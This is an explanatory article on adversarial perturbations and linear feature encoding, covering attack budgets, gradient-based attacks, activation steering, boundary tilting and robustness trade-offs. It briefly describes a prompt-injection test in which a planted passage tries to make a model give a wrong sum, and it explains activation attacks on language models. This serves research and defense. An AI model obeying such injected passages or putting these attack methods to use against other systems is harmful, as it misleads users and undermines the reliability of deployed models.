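# Adversarial input perturbations and linear feature encoding in language models

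## Adversarial inputs and linear features

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label. Suppose it correctly labels a photograph of a cat. Adding random noise too faint for a person to see almost never changes the label. But an attacker who knows the network can often find an equally faint change that makes it return "dog". This is an adversarial perturbation, a small change to the input chosen to make a model give a wrong output or an output the attacker wants.

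Language models have the same weakness in a less clear-cut form. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes tests in which a model receives a sum such as 74 + 98 and a passage that its instructions tell it to ignore. A person who followed the instructions would answer 172. The attacker writes the passage to make the model answer 42 in one version of the test, and one more than the true sum in another.

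The choice of change matters much more than its size, probably because of how networks store information. Many properties of an input, such as whether a text is in French, seem to correspond to directions in the space of a network's internal numbers. A change that lines up with one of these directions can affect the output far more than most changes of the same size, which don't line up closely with any of them.

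### Budgets

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) defines two kinds of attack on a classifier *f*, both of which add a change *δ* to an input *x*. An untargeted attack succeeds if *f*(*x* + *δ*) differs from *f*(*x*), while a targeted attack succeeds only if *f*(*x* + *δ*) equals a label fixed in advance. The targeted condition is stricter because, with a thousand possible labels, 999 would count as success for an untargeted attack and only one for a targeted attack.

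The definition also requires that a person would still give the original label. No program can check that directly, so researchers limit the size of *δ* to a perturbation budget and assume that any change within it preserves the true label. The two standard measures of size are the L-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single coordinate, and the L2 norm, which is the ordinary length of *δ*, computed as the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates.

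If an attacker changes the input (0.5, 0.2, 0.8) by (+0.1, −0.1, +0.1), the change has an L-infinity norm of 0.1, because no coordinate moves further than that. Its L2 norm is √0.03, or about 0.17. The change therefore fits an L-infinity budget of 0.1 but exceeds an L2 budget of 0.1. To meet the L2 budget, the attacker could shrink each step to about 0.058, or change one coordinate by 0.1 and leave the other two alone. The gap between the two budgets widens as the number of coordinates grows, and real inputs have thousands.

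### From text to logits

Before a language model can process text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers learned during training. In Llama 3 8B, an openly available model from Meta, each embedding has 4,096 numbers and the vocabulary has more than 128,000 tokens.

From here on, the model is a transformer, a stack of layers that share one running vector per token position, called the residual stream. The stream starts as the token's embedding, and each layer computes something from it and adds the result back. The first half of a layer, attention, brings in information from other positions. The second half, a small network called the MLP, works on each position separately. In Işık's example in *Linear Representation Hypothesis & Superposition*, some of the MLP's units respond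 to "Michael" and "Jordan" occurring together, and the MLP then adds the information that this person plays basketball. The vector at a given layer and position is called an activation.

After the last layer, the model computes the dot product of the final vector with a stored vector for each token in the vocabulary, multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding up the results. Each dot product is that token's logit, its score as the next token, and the softmax function turns all the logits into probabilities. An attack on a language model must ultimately raise the logit of a token the attacker wants or lower the logit of one the attacker wants to suppress.

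A "small" change is easy to define for pixels, embeddings and activations because their values can change by small amounts, such as a hundredth of a pixel's range. Text is discrete, so replacing one token switches its embedding to another row of the table, however minor the edit looks. Researchers instead use two measures, which give conflicting results. One counts changed tokens, so inserting "not" into a sentence is a small edit even though it reverses the meaning. The other measures whether the meaning is preserved, so a paraphrase is a small edit even if it replaces nearly every token. Scoring how well meaning is preserved also requires a judge. *BadThink* (2025), which concerns attacks through training data, used a language model to rate from 0 to 1 how well a candidate text matched a set of examples in content, logical form and style. The reliability of a perturbation limit based on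 such ratings depends on the model that assigns them.

### What the attacker can reach

In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) sorts attackers by their goals, capabilities and knowledge. Three kinds of access matter most for perturbations.

An attacker who has the model's weights, the numbers that define it, has white-box access. They can compute the gradient, which measures how a slight change in each input coordinate affects the model's error, and move the input in the direction that raises the error fastest. Projected gradient descent, the standard method for images, repeats this step and moves the input back within the allowed limit whenever the total change exceeds it.

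Most users of a commercial chatbot have black-box access, meaning they can only send inputs and read outputs. An attacker with this access must search by trial and error, or build the attack on a model of their own and hope it also works on the target. Attacks transferred this way often work, and Stevinson and colleagues set out partly to explain why.

The third kind of access is to embeddings or activations. In an activation attack, the attacker bypasses the text and adds a vector inside the model while it runs. This access also has harmless uses. For example, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a method that guides the model by placing trained vectors in front of the input embeddings. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine has this access along with the weights, while someone typing into a web page has neither. Activation attacks are convenient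 to study because ordinary norms and gradients apply to them. But a successful one does not show that any text would have the same effect, since the altered vector may be far from any that real tokens produce.

### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents. According to the linear representation hypothesis, an activation *h* is approximately a sum of feature directions, each scaled by the strength of its feature:

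*h* ≈ Σⱼ *a*ⱼ*v*ⱼ

Here *v*ⱼ is the direction for feature *j*, and *a*ⱼ is how strongly the feature is present. In a three-dimensional layer where "is in French" lies along (1, 0, 0) and "is formal" along (0, 1, 0), a text with activation (2, 0.5, 0) is strongly French and slightly formal. The dot product of the activation with a feature's direction, called a readout, recovers the feature's strength. The French readout in this example is 2. A logit is also a readout, along the stored vector for a token. Readouts in real models are less clean, partly because the models appear to hold more features than dimensions, along directions that overlap (superposition).

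The linear representation hypothesis has quickly become popular but is still imprecise. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted two new papers that used the term in 2022 and 447 in 2025. They separate a strong version, in which every feature is a direction, from a weak one, in which some features are. Known counterexamples refute the strong version. The weak version is hard to refute because its defenders can always say that a counterexample is not one of the features they meant. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim tied to one model, one layer, one feature and one set of inputs. For example, in GPT-J and OLMo 7B, the relation between a country and its capital was linear, but the relation between a company and its chief executive was not. This difference was associated with how often the two names occurred together in the training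 text. Layers also matter, since the mathematical arguments for linear structure apply to the last layer, while most experiments find the clearest directions in the middle layers.

### Finding a direction

The simplest way to find a feature's direction is to average the activations for prompts with the feature and subtract the average for prompts without it. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes this difference-in-means estimate as widely used. If features are encoded linearly, the activations of two texts that differ only in one feature should differ only along that feature's direction. Averaging over many texts should cancel other differences, except those that consistently separate the two sets. For example, if all the French prompts are recipes and the other prompts are not, the estimated direction will reflect both French and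 cooking.

A linear probe is a classifier trained on activations with known labels. It learns a direction that separates the labels as well as possible. Its accuracy depends heavily on choosing the right feature. Lee and colleagues recount an experiment on a small transformer that had learned to predict moves in Othello. Probes that distinguished black pieces from white ones reached 62 to 75 percent accuracy, while probes for "my piece" against "your piece" reached 99 percent at the fourth layer. A probe can also score well by memorising which words carry which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) points to control tasks as the way to check for this. In a control task, researchers give words random labels and train the probe again. A probe that still does well is suspect.

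Both methods need someone to name the feature first, but a sparse autoencoder does not. This second, smaller network learns a large set of directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of only a few of them. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many directions. Researchers then look at the texts on which each direction is active and try to identify what they have in common. In Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, they found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge, and strengthening it steered the model's replies towards the bridge. However, good evaluation scores for sparse autoencoders need careful interpretation. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several evaluations.

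### Reading and steering

A model may not use a direction even if a feature can be read from it, because the information may be a by-product that no later layer uses. To test whether the model uses the direction, researchers remove the activation's component along it, or add more of it, and observe the output. Adding is called steering, and it replaces *h* with *h* + *αd*, where *d* is the direction and *α* sets the strength. These interventions give better evidence than a probe's accuracy because they test whether changing the activation changes the output, which an attacker needs it to do.

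Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, steered the choice of output language in Qwen 3.5-2B, a small open model with 24 layers. He took activations for 20,000 pairs of sentences with the same meaning in two languages, split their variation into independent directions, and kept the one that best separated the languages. Without steering, English prompts produced no Chinese. Steering along the language direction at layer 18 raised the share of Chinese characters in the output to 0.994, while random directions of the same length raised it to 0.027. Steering from Chinese toward English lowered the share from 0.890 to 0.001 with the language direction and only to 0.866 with random ones.

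The comparison with random directions is the main evidence, and it is hard to explain unless the model uses this direction. However, Srivastav got these figures with a large push, five times the average distance between the two languages. Weaker pushes also worked in some cases, and at layer 18 a push of twice that distance cut the Chinese share to 0.003. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) proposes testing a direction with a change the same size as one produced by a real difference in the prompt. Steering experiments would be more informative about attacks if this were routine.

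In the same experiment, however, removing the direction in the early and middle layers left the share of Chinese output at its baseline. Only removal at the last layer lowered it, to 0.176. So pushing along a direction can change the output even in layers where the model does not need that direction to carry the information. Steering at the last layer tended to produce repetitive text. In Llama-3.2-1B, a smaller model, random pushes in the late layers also shifted the language somewhat. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) adds that directions can drift between layers or languages, and that separate features are rarely at exact right angles.

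### Days of the week

Some features do not fit on a single line. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) grouped similar directions from sparse autoencoders and found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B both represent the days of the week, and the months, in order around a circle. A circle takes two dimensions, so no single direction can represent it. The paper still counts these features as linear in a wider sense, because each lies in a plane of activation space and the model can add it to other features. Some models also represent numbers along a spiral when they do addition.

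Engels and colleagues also tested whether models use the circle. They asked questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, then moved the activation to another day's place on the circle. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 also has the circle but got only 8 of the 49 weekday questions right, compared with 31 for Mistral.

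They suspected that the circle was continuous because "very late on Monday" shifted the activation slightly towards Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found that it was not. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while a push of the same length out of the plane changed it by one to two hours.

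Their sensitivity measurements are more directly relevant to perturbations. They moved an early activation in Llama-3.1-8B around the circle in equal steps and recorded how much the output changed. The output hardly changed near each of the seven days but changed quickly between them. The same experiment on an activation close to the output gave a much smoother response, so the layers in between create most of the unevenness. The effect of a perturbation therefore depends on the activation's starting position and the number of layers remaining, as well as on the perturbation's size and direction.

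## How small changes add up across many dimensions

A linear classifier multiplies each input coordinate by a weight, adds the products and chooses a label by the sign of the total. It has no later layers to distort a perturbation, so simple arithmetic gives its response to an attack. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that the same arithmetic is the main reason deep networks are vulnerable to such attacks. Earlier researchers had tended to blame extreme nonlinearity.

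### The linear argument

Write the classifier's score as *w*·*x*, the dot product of a weight vector and an input with *n* coordinates. After an attacker adds *δ*, the score is *w*·*x* + *w*·*δ*, so the attack contributes *w*·*δ* whatever the input was. Under a budget of *ε* per coordinate, the term *w*ᵢ*δ*ᵢ can be at most *ε*|*w*ᵢ|. The attacker reaches that maximum by moving coordinate *i* by the full *ε* in the direction of the weight's sign. Doing this for every coordinate gives the best perturbation, *ε* sign(*w*), which raises the score by

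*ε*(|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*w*ₙ|) = *ε*‖*w*‖₁

The sum in brackets is the L1 norm of *w*. If the weights have average magnitude *m*, the shift is *εmn*, so it doubles when the number of coordinates *n* doubles, even though no coordinate moves by more than *ε*. To lower the score instead, an attacker reverses the sign of every change.

Suppose instead that each coordinate moves by *ε* up or down at random. The terms partly cancel, and their sum has a typical size of *ε* times the L2 norm of *w*, which is about *εm*√*n* for weights of similar size. The chosen change therefore shifts the sum about √*n* times as much as the random one, which is 10 times as much for a hundred coordinates and 100 times for ten thousand. In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) proved that linear classifiers are more robust to random noise than to chosen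 perturbations by a factor proportional to √*n*.

The same factor applies to readouts in a language model. A Llama 3 8B activation has 4,096 coordinates, so a random push would typically have to be about 64 times as long as a push along a feature's direction to move that feature's readout as far. This helps explain why random directions had so little effect in Srivastav's steering experiments.

### Ten thousand weak coordinates

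In a simple example, inputs have 10,000 coordinates and belong to one of two classes, plus or minus. Each coordinate has mean +0.05 in the plus class and −0.05 in the minus class, with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1. Guessing the class from the sign of a single coordinate is right only 52 percent of the time.

A classifier with all weights equal to 1 adds up the coordinates. For a plus input, the signal contributes 10,000 × 0.05 = 500 to the score, while the noise has a standard deviation of only √10,000 = 100. The classifier is wrong when the noise falls more than five standard deviations below its mean, which happens for about one in 3.5 million inputs.

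An attacker now lowers every coordinate by 0.1, a tenth of the noise in each one. The score drops by 1,000, so its mean goes from +500 to −500, and the classifier favours the wrong label as strongly as it favoured the right one. If each coordinate instead changed by 0.1 in a random direction, the score would move by about 10, well within its ordinary noise of 100.

The same signal could also sit in one coordinate. Suppose the first coordinate has mean +5 or −5 and a weight of 1, while the other 9,999 are pure noise and have a weight of 0. The score then has a signal of 5 and noise of 1, so accuracy is unchanged.

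| | Signal spread over 10,000 coordinates | Signal in one coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score of the plus class | 500 | 5 |
| Noise in the score | 100 | 1 |
| L2 distance from the class mean to the boundary | 5 | 5 |
| Per-coordinate change needed to reach the boundary | 0.05 | 5 |

The L2 distance is the mean score divided by the length of *w*, which is 500/100 in one case and 5/1 in the other. These distances are equal because the second problem is a rotation of the first, and rotation preserves lengths. Spreading the signal across coordinates therefore makes no difference to an attacker with an L2 budget. It does help an attacker with a per-coordinate budget, because rotation doesn't preserve the largest coordinate, and the change needed per coordinate is 100 times smaller when the signal is spread out. It also makes the attack harder to see, since noise of size 1 hides a shift of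 0.05 but not a shift of 5.

Under both budgets, a change of length 5 in a well-chosen direction reaches the boundary, while a change in a random direction would need a length of about 500.

### The fast gradient sign method

A deep network's loss is not a linear function of its input, but close to any one input a linear function approximates it, with the gradient in the role of the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore replaced *w* with the gradient of the loss *J*:

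*δ* = *ε* sign(∇ₓ*J*)

In the fast gradient sign method, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss for the correct label, keeps only the signs, and takes one step of size *ε*. For logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities, this step is exactly the worst change within the budget. For a deep network, the attacker is guessing that the loss keeps rising in the same direction. Goodfellow and colleagues expected this to work because designers build networks largely from linear or nearly linear parts to make them easier to train.

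"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" reports attacks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, that changed each pixel by up to 0.25. The error rate of a logistic regression model trained to tell 3s from 7s rose from 1.6 percent to 99 percent. A maxout network, a deep network made of piecewise linear units, misclassified 89.4 percent of the altered digits with an average confidence of 97.6 percent. A change of 0.25 is visible, but people still read the digits easily because MNIST images are nearly pure black and white. On a photograph, changing each pixel by up to 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, was enough to change the label given by GoogLeNet, a large image classifier.

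The same paper contains more specific evidence for linearity. As the researchers increased *ε* along the attack direction for one digit, the network's logits changed in nearly straight segments, and the wrong labels persisted over wide ranges of *ε*. They also attacked a radial basis function network, which is far from linear because it responds strongly only near points it has learned. It misclassified 55.4 percent of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2 percent. When they trained a maxout network on digits with random changes of ±0.25, it still failed on 86.2 percent of attacked digits. Random changes have an average dot product of zero with any fixed direction, so training on them did little to make the network resist changes along the attack direction.

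If an adversarial perturbation works by adding up small changes across many coordinates, an attacker who can alter only a few coordinates should struggle. Godfrey (2023), in *How Many Dimensions Are Required To Find an Adversarial Example*, tested this on a ResNet50 image classifier whose inputs have about 150,000 coordinates. When the attack could alter only a small, random set of them, adversarial examples were hard to find even when large changes were allowed.

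Linearity may also explain why attacks transfer between models. To first order, any input change whose dot product with a model's loss gradient is positive raises the loss, so an attack made on one model can work on another without matching the second model's gradient exactly. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that models trained for the same task learn similar weights and are therefore vulnerable to changes in similar directions. They created attacks using a maxout network and tested them on a shallow linear classifier. When both models erred, they chose the same wrong label 84.6 percent of the time, compared with 54.3 percent for the maxout network and a radial basis function network.

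*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption of local linearity. A network with piecewise linear units divides its input space into regions and is exactly linear within each. The researchers computed where a straight line from an image to its fast-gradient-sign version crosses from one region to another. The line passed through many regions, and tended to pass through more than lines in random directions did, so the network is not strictly linear over the length of an attack. The paper presents this as a refutation of the linear explanation, but the result is less damaging because the attack works as long as the slope stays roughly the same from region to region, and counting crossings doesn't measure how much the slope changes.

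### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin (2016) objected in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* that high dimension alone does not make a linear classifier vulnerable to small perturbations. The attack's contribution to the score grows in proportion to the dimension *n*, but so does the clean score if the weights and pixels keep the same distribution, so the ratio between the two stays constant.

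One experiment tested whether more pixels make a linear classifier easier to fool. It used MNIST 3s and 7s at their original 28×28 pixels and enlarged to 200×200 by interpolation, with slight noise added. The classifier, a linear support vector machine, had an error rate of 2.7 percent at both sizes. Making it misclassify 99 percent of the digits took a perturbation of length 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. That is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so having about fifty times as many pixels did not make the classifier easier to fool.

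The objection also holds in the example above. With only 100 coordinates of mean 0.05, the clean score is 5, and an adversarial change of 0.1 per coordinate still turns it into −5. But the noise in the score is now 10, so the classifier is right only 69 percent of the time. Each of the 100 coordinates would need a mean of 0.5 to restore the original accuracy, and an attacker would then have to change each by 0.5 to reach the boundary. At a fixed accuracy, the required change per coordinate falls as 1/√*n*, provided the extra coordinates add independent evidence. Enlarging an image adds no independent evidence, because the new pixels repeat their neighbours. Tanay and Griffin's result therefore rules out the pixel count as a cause, but not the reliance on many weak, independent signals.

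Another of their examples supports the same interpretation. They made images whose left half was random noise and whose right half was all black in one class and all white in the other. The trained classifier ignored the left half and weighted the right half evenly. Moving a black-class image towards the boundary turned its right half grey, and moving it further turned that half white, so the result was a real member of the other class. The evidence is spread over 5,000 pixels, but any one of them is enough to identify the class, and an attacker has to change all of them by a visible amount.

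Tanay and Griffin themselves attribute adversarial examples to the angle of the classifier's boundary. Suppose all the data lie on the horizontal axis, with the two class means at (1, 0) and (−1, 0). A vertical boundary through the origin separates the classes and is at distance 1 from each mean. If the boundary is rotated by 81 degrees, so that it is almost horizontal, every data point stays on its correct side, but the distance from each mean to the boundary falls to cos 81°, or about 0.16. An attacker can then cross the boundary with a short, mostly vertical step, even though natural inputs never vary vertically.

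Real data vary at least slightly in every direction, but a classifier's boundary can still tilt a long way with little effect on accuracy. In Tanay and Griffin's calculation with Gaussian data, the variance along the tilt direction was a millionth of the variance across the boundary, and tilting from 9 to 81 degrees changed only 0.2 percent of the labels. Training for accuracy therefore does little to prevent a bad tilt. They also found that support vector machines tilted most when they overfitted for lack of regularisation, the penalty that discourages large weights.

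Tilting, unlike spreading, shortens the L2 distance itself. The 10,000-coordinate classifier has no tilt, since its weights point from one class mean to the other. It has no adversarial examples under Tanay and Griffin's strict criterion, because lowering every coordinate of a plus input by 0.1 produces an input with exactly the statistics of a minus input. Whether that counts as fooling the classifier depends on whether the weak coordinates carry real evidence about the label.

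*Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) uses MNIST to illustrate how much the distance to an error can depend on direction. It compares two hypothetical sets of errors, each bounded by a flat surface. The first lay along a direction in which the digits vary a great deal, covered 1 percent of the data, and was 6.6 units from an average digit. The second lay along a direction of low variance and covered only 0.01 percent of the data, but was 0.084 units away. Errors can therefore be very rare in testing and still be very close to almost every input.

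*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training works by removing tilt along such directions. But tilting cannot be the full explanation, because researchers have also found adversarial examples that stay on the surface where natural data lie, as *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) points out. A boundary that is too close to the data only in directions off that surface would not produce these examples.

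### Gradient size and input size

The formula *εmn* treats the average weight *m* as fixed while *n* grows. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) corrected this by accounting for standard initialisation, which gives each weight a variance inversely proportional to the number of inputs so that signals stay roughly the same size from layer to layer. The typical weight is then about 1/√*n*, and the shift grows as *n*/√*n* = √*n*. In the example above, using weights of 0.01 instead of 1 would give a clean score of 5, noise of 1 and a shift of 10 under attack, leaving every decision unchanged.

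More generally, the largest increase in loss within a perturbation budget is, to a first approximation, the size of the budget times a norm of the loss gradient. This is the L1 norm for a per-coordinate budget and the L2 norm for an L2 budget. A change of constant size per pixel has an L2 length that grows as √*n*, where *n* is the number of pixels, so a fair comparison between image sizes has to enlarge the L2 budget at the same rate. Vulnerability then scales as *n* times the average size of a gradient coordinate under either norm. To stay robust as images grow, a network would need gradient coordinates that shrink at least as fast as 1/*n*, but at initialisation they shrink only as 1/√*n*. If the L2 budget is fixed instead, the predicted vulnerability does not grow, because the gradient's L2 norm is independent of *n*.

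The proof covers fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU units, which pass positive values and set negative ones to zero. It assumes independent random weights with the standard variance, and that each ReLU blocks half of its inputs regardless of the weights. Training breaks these assumptions, and the theorems do not cover networks with residual connections, such as transformers.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the prediction on trained networks. They enlarged the 32×32 photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, then trained networks with similar structures and equal parameter counts on each size. The L1 norm of the gradient still grew in proportion to √*n*, and vulnerability rose with it, while accuracy on clean images did not depend on image size. Stronger adversarial training slowed this growth and eventually stopped it,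 but somewhat reduced accuracy.

Their measurements also bear on the dispute about linearity. They trained convolutional networks with several kinds of gradient penalty and with adversarial training, then attacked them with perturbations of up to 0.5 percent of the pixel range. Vulnerability tracked the average gradient norm almost exactly, regardless of the training method. At least for changes that small, a first-order approximation accounts for most of the damage, even though the perturbations cross many linear regions.

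These results seem to contradict Tanay and Griffin, who also enlarged images and saw no loss of robustness. The difference probably lies in the classifiers. Their support vector machine learned smooth weights, so neighbouring pixels had similar effects. In a randomly initialised network, the weights of neighbouring pixels often have opposite signs. Their contributions largely cancel on a smooth image, but an attacker can make them add up by matching the sign of each pixel's change to the sign of its weight.

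Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) proved in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* that enlarging images by copying pixels need not make classifiers easier to fool. They replaced each MNIST pixel with a block of identical pixels. A classifier can average each block and pass the resulting small image to the original classifier, so the best achievable robustness per pixel is the same at every size. Ordinary training did not produce such a classifier, and the classifiers it produced for the larger digits were much easier to fool. This extra fragility came from the training, because with adversarial training the L2 change needed to fool the classifier doubled each time the side length doubled, as the theorem predicts for the best possible classifier.

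### Concentration of measure

Another argument does not depend on the classifier. In high dimensions, most points on a sphere lie close to any region that is not too small, an effect known as concentration of measure. A classifier can therefore be wrong on only a small fraction of points while almost every point lies close to an error.

Gilmer and colleagues studied the effect using an artificial task in which a network must tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3. In 500 dimensions, they trained a network on 50 million points and found no errors in a further 20 million. Yet an attack that stayed on the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

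"Adversarial Spheres" proves that for any classifier separating two concentric spheres in *n* dimensions, a fixed error rate on the inner sphere limits the average distance to the nearest error to order 1/√*n*. Errors are farthest from other points on average when they form a cap around one pole. On a sphere of radius 1 in three dimensions, a cap covering 1 percent of the surface begins at a height of 0.98. In 500 dimensions, each coordinate of a random point has a standard deviation of 1/√500, or about 0.045, so the same 1 percent cap begins at a height of about 0.10. Most points lie near the equator, so they are a short distance from the cap. The trained networks came close to the limit whatever their architecture, so only a much lower error rate could have made them more robust.

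A model that makes no errors on any input has no adversarial examples, and one small network of squaring units achieved this with unlimited training data. Its decisions depend on 500 coefficients, and it is perfect when all of them lie in a certain range. With a million training examples, 325 of the coefficients fell outside that range, although the estimated error rate was about 10⁻²⁰. The effects of the wrong coefficients average out on a random input, but an attacker can change the input in the directions where the coefficients are worst. As in the 10,000-coordinate example, many small effects that are harmless on their own can cause an error when an attacker combines them.

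Shafahi and colleagues proved a bound that does not require the classifier to make any mistakes. Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the sphere. A random member of that class is either misclassified or within distance *ε* of a point with another label, with probability at least

1 − *V*√(π/8) exp(−(*n* − 1)*ε*²/2)

Here *V* is the highest density of the class relative to an even spread over the sphere. For an evenly spread class in 500 dimensions, with *ε* = 0.1, the probability is at least 95 percent. But if any part of the class is 20 times as dense as an even spread, the bound drops below zero and guarantees nothing. The theorem therefore needs classes that are spread out, and this requirement loosens only as *n* or *ε* grows.

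The choice of norm matters for images with pixel values between 0 and 1, which occupy a cube. Shafahi and colleagues obtained a useful bound for L2 budgets, which can reasonably grow as √*n*, where *n* is the number of pixel values. Their general bound for per-coordinate budgets uses the same formula, and at 0.1 per pixel it guarantees nothing, even for a class spread evenly over the cube. This reflects the geometry of the cube. If a classifier looks at one pixel and divides the cube at 0.5, a per-coordinate change of 0.1 can flip only inputs whose pixel is already within 0.1 of that threshold. If the classifier summed all the pixels instead, the same budget would flip almost every evenly spread input. The linear argument can be used to identify which boundaries are weak against a per-coordinate attack, but concentration cannot, because it has to cover all boundaries at once.

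Natural images violate the assumption that classes are spread out, because neighbouring pixels are highly correlated and each class therefore occupies a tiny part of the cube at very high density. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves a converse to the inevitability results, showing that if a robust classifier exists, at least one class must concentrate most of its probability in a small volume. Natural images may well meet this condition, but it doesn't guarantee that a robust classifier exists.

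Researchers have also estimated the limit on real datasets. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) used samples from several image benchmarks and concluded that concentration is not the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable. With tighter estimates, *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) found strong evidence that it is not the main cause on the benchmarks tested. Gilmer and colleagues' MNIST figures support this conclusion. Their hypothetical error set covering 1 percent of the data was 6.6 units from the average digit, while an ordinary convolutional network with a 0.7 percent error rate had its nearest error only 1.3 units away, so the network could have been far more robust at the same error rate. A recent textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), also concludes that concentration probably does not explain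 practical adversarial examples by itself.

The data also affect how easily a classifier is fooled. Shafahi and colleagues compared digits enlarged to 56×56, which have 3,136 coordinates, with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072. Both tasks have ten classes, yet the photograph classifiers were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. Because the number of coordinates is almost the same, the researchers attribute at least part of the gap to the greater variety within each class of photographs.

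## Weak evidence in the data and the fragility it brings

A classifier that adds up thousands of weak signals can be almost perfect on clean inputs and still fail when an attacker shifts each signal slightly, as in the 10,000-coordinate example. Ignoring the weak signals would avoid this, but ordinary training rewards accuracy, and any signal that correlates with the label can improve accuracy a little. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a simple kind of data for which they could calculate how much relying on weak signals lowers accuracy under attack.

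### One strong feature and many weak ones

In their model, the label *y* is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first coordinate, *x*₁, equals *y* with probability *p* and −*y* otherwise. Each of the other *d* coordinates is *ηy*, where *η* is small, plus independent Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Tsipras and colleagues call the coordinates features, so a feature here is part of the input, not a direction in activation space.

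Suppose that *p* is 0.95, *d* is 10,000 and *η* is 0.03. A classifier that uses only *x*₁ is right 95 percent of the time, and one that uses a single weak feature is right 51 percent of the time. Averaging all the weak features cancels most of their noise, leaving a standard deviation of 1/√*d*, or 0.01. A classifier that uses this average is therefore right 99.9 percent of the time, and its accuracy exceeds 99 percent whenever *η* is at least 3/√*d*.

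An attacker with a per-coordinate budget of 2*η*, here 0.06, can subtract 2*ηy* from every weak feature. This moves their mean from *ηy* to −*ηy*, as if the label were reversed, so their average now gives the wrong label 99.9 percent of the time. The same budget is too small to change the sign of *x*₁, which has magnitude 1.

### The trade-off theorem

A cleverer classifier might try to use the weak features for accuracy and *x*₁ for protection. Tsipras and colleagues proved that this cannot work here. Any classifier with an accuracy of at least 1 − *δ* on clean data has an accuracy under this attack of at most

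*δp*/(1 − *p*)

For *p* = 0.95, the bound is 19*δ*, so a classifier that is 99 percent accurate on clean data can be at most 19 percent accurate under attack, and one that is 96 percent accurate on clean data can be at most 76 percent accurate under attack.

On clean data, *x*₁ disagrees with the weak features on 5 percent of inputs, and it is wrong on all of them. A classifier with an overall error rate of 1 percent can misclassify at most a fifth of these inputs, so it must follow the weak features on at least four fifths. The attack reverses the weak features and leaves *x*₁ unchanged, which raises the share of disagreements to 95 percent. The classifier still follows the weak features on at least four fifths of these inputs, where they are now wrong, so its accuracy is at most a fifth of 95 percent, or 19 percent.

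The theorem requires a per-coordinate budget of at least 2*η* and a value of *p* that is at least 0.5 but less than 1. If *p* were 1, a classifier could be perfectly accurate and robust using only *x*₁. The weak features must also be independent of *x*₁ once the label is known. Under these conditions, the bound applies to every classifier, including one trained on unlimited data.

A classifier that uses only *x*₁ meets the bound exactly, with 95 percent accuracy both on clean data and under attack. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, under slightly stricter conditions on *p* and *η*, ordinary training of a support vector machine gives more than 99 percent accuracy on clean data and less than 1 percent under attack. Adversarial training, which trains on inputs perturbed to maximise the model's loss, instead leads the classifier to rely on *x*₁ alone.

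Real image classifiers show a similar pattern. Tsipras and colleagues used ordinary training on CIFAR-10 to produce a network with 92.2 percent accuracy on clean photographs and 0 percent under an attack that could change each coordinate by up to 8/255. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy to 79.6 percent and raised accuracy under attack to 41.9 percent. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compares 18 classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and reports that smaller changes tended to be enough to fool the more accurate ones.

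These results fit the theorem but do not show that the trade-off is unavoidable for photographs, since better training methods or more data might reduce it. Tsipras and colleagues found more direct evidence that weak features matter when they trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that correlated very weakly with the label, while adversarial training gave none to pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold set by the size of the perturbation allowed. A classifier given ordinary training on only the most strongly correlated pixels was more robust than the adversarially trained one.

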